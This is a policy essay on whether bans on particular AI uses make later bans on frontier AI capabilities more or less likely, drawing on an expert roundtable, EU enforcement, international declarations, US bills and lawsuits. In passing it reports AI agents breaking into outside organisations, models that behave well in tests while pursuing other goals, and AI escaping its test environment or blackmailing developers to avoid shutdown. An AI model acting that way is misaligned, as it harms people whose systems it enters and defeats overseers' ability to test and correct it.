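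Even a ban that reveals little about political support might help build it. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately in London to discuss red lines at a conference called the Athens Roundtable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that they broadly agreed on using existing laws and coalitions before attempting an ambitious treaty. They thought model laws and coordinated enforcement could gradually make red lines more politically viable. The participants included officials and people from frontier AI companies, so they knew the obstacles. But their view was a forecast, and The Future Society helps run the red lines campaign.

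An earlier ban could help in at least four ways, and each meets a different obstacle when the next ban concerns frontier capabilities.

#### Legal wording

Legislators find it easier to copy a tested definition than to write a new one. Most of Article 5 defines practices, such as inferring a worker's emotions, whereas a frontier capability ban has to define an ability and a test for it. The experts in London saw this problem with self-improvement. AI already helps to train other AI, so any limit on the process would look arbitrary, and people would argue about where to set it.

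The dispute over evidence does the most to limit how much political support carries over from use bans to capability bans. Victims of nudification could show legislators exactly which images they wanted to stop, but people who disagree about how AI might escape control will also disagree about which abilities a law should forbid.

Some European wording would transfer better. A legislator could adapt the nudification ban's requirement for reasonable safeguards to cover instructions for making a nerve agent. The result would be a narrow capability ban that companies could obey without giving up their next model.

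The AI Act's rules on powerful models may be more useful to drafters than its prohibitions in Article 5. Those rules presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Sanders–Casar bill would begin its pause at the same threshold, though its sponsors may not have copied it from the Act.

For weapons, the best precedents may be existing treaties that aren't about AI. Several of the experts in London wanted courts to apply the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to AI, because a new treaty could turn out weaker.

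#### Regulators' skill and powers

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its powers over frontier models began on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three weeks later, the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

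The EU AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The office had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

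The office can do more than impose fines. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A regulator that has learned how to test a frontier model and order it off the market could also enforce a ban on releasing dangerous ones, though it would need new law to do so.

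The AI Office is probably the best example of something the AI Act created that a frontier capability ban could use. But the office's powers over models come from the duties that France, Germany and Italy resisted in 2023, not from the Act's bans on uses. Those bans might have helped indirectly by making the whole Act more popular, though nobody has shown that they did.

Military power is the main obstacle. The AI Office can't inspect work that falls under the national security exemption, and a recall in Europe doesn't stop a company from training a larger model in California or the American government from buying it. The office's authority is uncertain even over the civilian incidents, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This may be partly because the Act excludes testing before release.

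#### Coalitions

Some people who worked on use bans have moved on to frontier AI. Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. So did Sergey Lagodinsky, who negotiated the Act for the Greens. Both have experience getting a difficult law through Brussels, and officials already know them.

Some campaigners never treated the two causes as separate. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) describe the Universal Guidelines for AI, an early set of principles that their organisation promoted. These included opposition to secret profiling and social scoring, as well as a duty for developers to shut down any system people could no longer control. Randolph and Rotenberg also credit a 2019 appeal by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, with influencing UNESCO's position on social scoring.

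Other groups have stayed with use bans. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), written for a UN meeting on AI governance, asks for enforceable red lines on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulation. It bases them on existing human rights law and describes AI's harm as "not a distant risk but a present reality". The organisation also asks the UN's scientific panel to study high-risk capabilities, so it may support wider bans later. But it would need a different argument for banning superintelligence, because it currently argues from present harm.

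The larger obstacle to reusing a coalition is that the costs of a capability ban would fall heavily on a few companies. Meta and Google could support the Take It Down Act because it didn't restrict their models. Some of that coalition's most useful members would become the main opponents of a ban on more capable models. Governments can change sides too. France fought for police exemptions and later asked for a ban on sexual deepfakes.

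#### Public expectations

A ban may also persuade voters that prohibiting AI is normal. Before Article 5, opponents could say that no serious government bans AI, but that objection is now harder to make, at least in Europe.

Americans, however, had accepted bans on dangerous products long before the EU wrote Article 5. Randolph and Rotenberg argue that AI bans would be ordinary, noting that the US consumer safety regulator banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths and that the Food and Drug Administration has banned powdered gloves. If they are right, Article 5 adds less to the case that AI bans are politically acceptable.

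Evidence of harm matters most in this channel. People who have watched governments ban products after injuries may expect injuries before the next ban. Recent bills in Congress seem to have been prompted more by frightening events than by earlier laws. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that sources told the news site Semafor an Anthropic researcher's resignation largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill.

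### When five votes are enough

Earlier use bans can decide a close vote on a frontier capability ban even if their influence is weak. Suppose the capability ban is 40 votes short. After an AI system causes a serious accident, 36 more legislators support it. Another 5 support it because the use bans have convinced them that regulators can enforce a prohibition. The ban passes with one vote to spare, but it would have fallen four votes short without the earlier bans.

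The precedent set by the use bans changed only five minds, while the accident won roughly seven times as many votes. The victory depended mostly on the accident, but neither was enough alone.

The precedent changes the result only if the accident brings between 35 and 39 votes, because the ban would fail with fewer and pass with more regardless. If every number from 0 to 99 were equally likely, the precedent would change the result one time in 20. A campaigner who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may find that chance worth years of work, but should also ask whether the same work could win more than five votes in some other way.

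### How could earlier laws make a frontier ban harder?

Earlier laws can also lose votes for a later ban, which the example leaves out. The most obvious way is by satisfying people who would otherwise have demanded more, as the 1963 ban on some nuclear tests may have done. A legislator who has voted for Article 5, or for compulsory testing of frontier models, can tell worried voters that the government has acted. If two legislators in the example withdrew their support for that reason, the precedent would add only three votes, and the ban would fail by one.

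Moderate laws on frontier models would probably satisfy more of this demand than use bans do. Someone who fears a loss of control over AI has little reason to feel safer when a law stops shops from using AI to read their staff's emotions, but might feel safer if an independent expert has tested the next frontier model.

Governments may also copy exemptions along with the bans. A defence ministry exempt from the AI Act could reasonably ask for the same treatment in the next AI law. The experts in London also expected governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight satisfies a red line, on the grounds that their country had to beat China. A ban on superintelligence with either loophole would leave the most dangerous work legal.

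Opponents also learn from each law they fight. Developers practised their arguments during the AI Act negotiations, and by 2026 the American industry had built a national campaign organisation. The experts in London named lobbying and threats to withdraw services as a major obstacle to red lines even on manipulation and children's safety, which many people would consider easier subjects than superintelligence.

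This preparation came mainly from fights over rules on models, since private companies hardly resisted Article 5. If a campaign passed only use bans that cost companies little, its opponents would get little practice, but so would its own members.

### What have governments agreed to internationally?

If support carried over easily, the governments that opposed social scoring should have been willing to limit frontier AI. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The United States wasn't a member at the time, but China was, even though its local scoring schemes had inspired much of the concern. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so a government could support it without changing anything.

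In September 2026 a much smaller group signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories included the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from some 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

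The Call for Control doesn't prohibit anything. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Such a meeting could lead to a ban, but the signatories didn't promise a ban.

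The contrast is smaller than the number of signatures suggests. UNESCO is a permanent organisation that spent years preparing its text, whereas the Call for Control was a new statement that leaders could still join. A missing signature doesn't necessarily mean opposition. France joined the Paris declaration on safety standards seven weeks later, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

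In UNESCO's recommendation, governments agreed that AI should never be used to score citizens. Five years later, in the Call for Control, a smaller group asked only for testing and further talks on frontier AI. We would expect this if the higher stakes made governments more cautious. It also suggests that the recommendation didn't give them enough confidence to propose a ban, although the Call for Control might have been even weaker without it.

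#### Türk's two requests

Volker Türk, Bachelet's successor at the UN, has gone further than most governments. In a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September (Türk 2026, *HRC 63*), he shared the fear of industry insiders that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He said AI was too powerful if it escaped its testing environment or blackmailed its developers to avoid being turned off. He asked the countries that host AI companies or are part of their supply chains to agree on red lines "at a minimum", with independent verification.

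Earlier in the speech, he had described reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and had joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. He was more definite about these weapons than about advanced AI, for which he wanted "cast iron guarantees" and red lines that governments still had to define. In the case of the weapons, people had reportedly died and he could name the use he wanted to forbid.

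Türk's speech is some evidence that an institution's interest in use bans can carry over to frontier AI. Bachelet had wanted to prohibit AI that violated human rights, and Türk extended the office's concern to human survival. But the reasons he gave were new incidents and warnings from the industry. He praised the European Commission for its work on platform accountability, and did not cite Article 5 as a reason for limits on powerful AI.

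#### What the experts expected to go wrong

At the Athens Roundtable, the experts listed obstacles for most of the kinds of red line they discussed. The obstacles largely match the three differences:

- *Loss of control:* any universal limit would need the United States and China to cooperate, and a model might behave well in tests while pursuing other goals.
- *Weapons of mass destruction:* rivalry between major powers discourages new treaties, and some states value the weapons.
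- *Control of power grids and other critical infrastructure:* a country that adopts AI slowly could lose money.
- *Military AI:* governments fear falling behind, and inspectors can't easily tell whether a person is really making the decision or just approving it.
- *Manipulation and children's safety:* companies may demand measurable proof of harm that appears slowly and differs from person to person.

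The last entry shows that use bans don't always have better evidence than capability bans. It is hard to prove that a chatbot damaged one child's development, even if many parents believe it did. The infrastructure entry shows that restrictions on use can be expensive too.

The experts disagreed about some proposals, and The Future Society doesn't present the list as a consensus. The list also doesn't show how often each obstacle has stopped a ban. It is useful because people who want red lines, including some from the companies that would have to obey them, named the same problems that opponents would.

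The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and met diplomats from more than 20 countries. By early December, the Call for Control and the Paris declaration were the closest that large groups of governments had come to such an agreement, and neither bans any AI capability.

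### What is Congress considering?

American legislators have moved faster in the last few months, but mostly towards licensing and testing. In July 2026, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, under uniform national rules meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

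By December, Congress had three stronger bills to consider. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

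The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a frontier capability ban. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of research. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Casar's proposed skinny bill has a similar aim, but under the SAFE AI Act Congress would delegate the decision instead of voting for a ban. Legislators who wouldn't vote to stop a major industry's research might still vote to let experts do so if necessary.

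A licensing law could therefore lead to a frontier capability ban without much help from use bans. But it might also delay one by satisfying legislators who want to do something. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. During those 18 months, supporters of a permanent ban would hear that Congress should wait and see how the new system worked.

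The timing gives little support to the idea that use bans drove these bills. The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, more than a year before the stronger bills appeared in late 2026. By then, AI agents had broken into real organisations and Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Take It Down may have taught legislators something about regulating AI, but the break-ins and the election seem more likely to explain why the bills appeared when they did.

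### Can a court order the ban instead?

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

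The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Two concern development: recursive self-improvement and building superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (usually defined as AI that matches people at most tasks). The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs cite recent break-ins and the executives' own warnings as evidence, so they use documented harm to seek protection against harm that hasn't happened.

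The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. Their involvement is better evidence for the coalition channel than any list of signatures, because both groups are known for opposing present harms and have committed money and lawyers to stopping frontier development. However, use bans may have had no influence on their position.

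A lawsuit also avoids some of the political obstacles. A company can't defeat it by funding candidates, and five defendants are easier to sue than thousands of deployers. But the defendants can pay for years of appeals, and a judge may hesitate to stop a major industry under a general consumer law.

An earlier use ban could help a little in such a case. California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs challenge business conduct that breaks another law, so a state ban on an AI use could give them a stronger legal basis. But it would probably help them stop only the banned use. To halt research on superintelligence, they would still have to persuade the judge that the research itself was unlawful.

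Some state governments have used lawsuits over harms to individual users to seek limits on AI development. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of giving information to school shooters, offering guidance on self-harm and addicting young people to ChatGPT. In September the state asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over similar harms. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

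After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. But these cases show how a complaint about what a chatbot told a teenager can become a demand to limit the next model. Documented harm connects the two, even if no one has passed a use ban.

No court had ruled by 13 November on the nonprofits' lawsuit against developers for refusing to stop. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A ban passed by Congress would protect developers from this second kind of claim, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring.
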